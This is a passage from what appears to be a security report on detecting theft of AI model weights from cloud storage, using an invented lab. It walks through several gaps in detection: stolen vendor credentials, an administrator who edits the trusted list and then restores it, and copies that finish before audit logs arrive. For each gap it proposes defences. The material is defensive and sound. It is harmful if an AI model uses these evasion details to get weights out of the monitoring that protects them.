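The daily total of log entries is a weak theft alarm, but it works well for detecting when logging stops. The invented lab expects about 80,000 entries a day. If the total falls to zero while the model is running, someone has switched off the log or it has broken. The lab should find out the same day, rather than months later when it investigates a theft.

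### A vendor's valid credentials, used from the expected place

Suppose a hosting firm runs the lab's model on ten servers and downloads the 400 files to each one every morning. A thief gets into one of the firm's machines and downloads the files again, using the firm's role from the firm's usual address. The boundary allows the request, and if the four rules exempt the firm, none of them fires. Uber's alerts did not fire in a similar situation.

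The lab's data-event log still contains the 400 extra reads, which are now 10% of the firm's daily 4,000. To use them as evidence, the lab needs to know how many reads to expect. The contract could require the firm to report the time of every server start. The lab would then match each set of 400 reads to a start and raise an alarm for any set left over. Failed downloads and retries would cause some mismatches, but far fewer than a day's reads.

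Temporary permission would be stricter. The firm would ask for access each time it starts a server, and the lab would grant it for 30 minutes. A thief would have to act within that window or request access themselves, and that request would appear in the lab's control-plane log.

Neither measure helps if the thief copies the files from the disk of a server that has already loaded them. The only records of the copying would then be in the firm's own machine and network logs. The contract would have to give the lab access to those logs, or at least require the firm to monitor them.

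### An administrator who can change the rules

A thief with an administrator's login can add an outside account to the trusted list, copy the weights, then restore the list. Learned detection is weak against this because changing permissions is part of an administrator's normal work.

AWS's free event history keeps the control-plane entry for each change even if the thief has stopped every other log. The lab can set an alarm that alerts people outside the storage team when anyone changes the boundary, the key policies or the logging.

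The lab can also divide the power to make such changes. If one group manages buckets, another manages the boundary and a third manages the logs, a single stolen login isn't enough. Requiring two people to approve each change to the boundary has the same effect. On AWS, organisation-wide policies don't apply to the account that manages the organisation, so the lab should keep no weights there and let very few people log in to it.

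A few administrators will always be able to undo these arrangements, if only to recover from mistakes. To detect theft by one of them, the lab depends on somebody reading the alarms.

### A copy that finishes before the log arrives

A server-side copy can be fast. If the provider copied the lab's 400 files at once, at 100 MB per second each, the copy would take 50 seconds. Data events take about five minutes to reach the lab's log, so the log would show everything the thief took, but only after the copy had finished.

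Processing events in batches makes the delay longer. One of Canale's combined methods had a median detection time of 3 seconds when it processed events as they arrived, 260 seconds in five-minute batches, and 39 minutes in hourly batches. A lab can remove the delay its own software adds, but it can't make the cloud provider deliver events faster.

The copy leaves a record, but a record alone does not stop the theft. The access boundary adds a barrier by checking the request before the copy starts, and encryption tied to approved hardware adds another.

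An alarm that comes five minutes late can still help if the data went to another account at the same provider, because the log entry contains that account's number and the provider can suspend the account. In the DNC theft, the thieves first copied the snapshots to their own cloud accounts and later moved them to other computers. AWS could have frozen the data in between. A lab could agree with its provider in advance on an emergency contact and on the evidence the provider would need to suspend another customer.

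### Weights in a vendor's storage

When a vendor stores the weights, the lab depends on the vendor's records, and several of the neoclouds that Wiz compared do not log reads.

A contract can supply the missing record if the vendor is able to produce one. The useful terms are specific:

- The vendor logs every read of the lab's files and sends the entries to the lab's log account as they arrive.
- The vendor keeps its own copy for at least a year, since outsiders often report a theft months later.
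- The vendor warns the lab within a day if someone misuses any credential that could open the weights, even if it has no evidence that anyone did.
- The vendor deletes the weights when the work ends and confirms this in writing.

If the vendor has no log of reads, the lab can log requests for a decryption key instead. The lab gives the vendor only encrypted files and keeps the key in its own account, where a key service releases it to approved hardware each time a server starts. If the vendor ran all 200 servers, the lab would see 200 key requests a day and could check each requesting machine against the vendor's list. Someone who copied the encrypted files would leave no trace in the lab's logs, but would have to request the key from the lab to use the copy.
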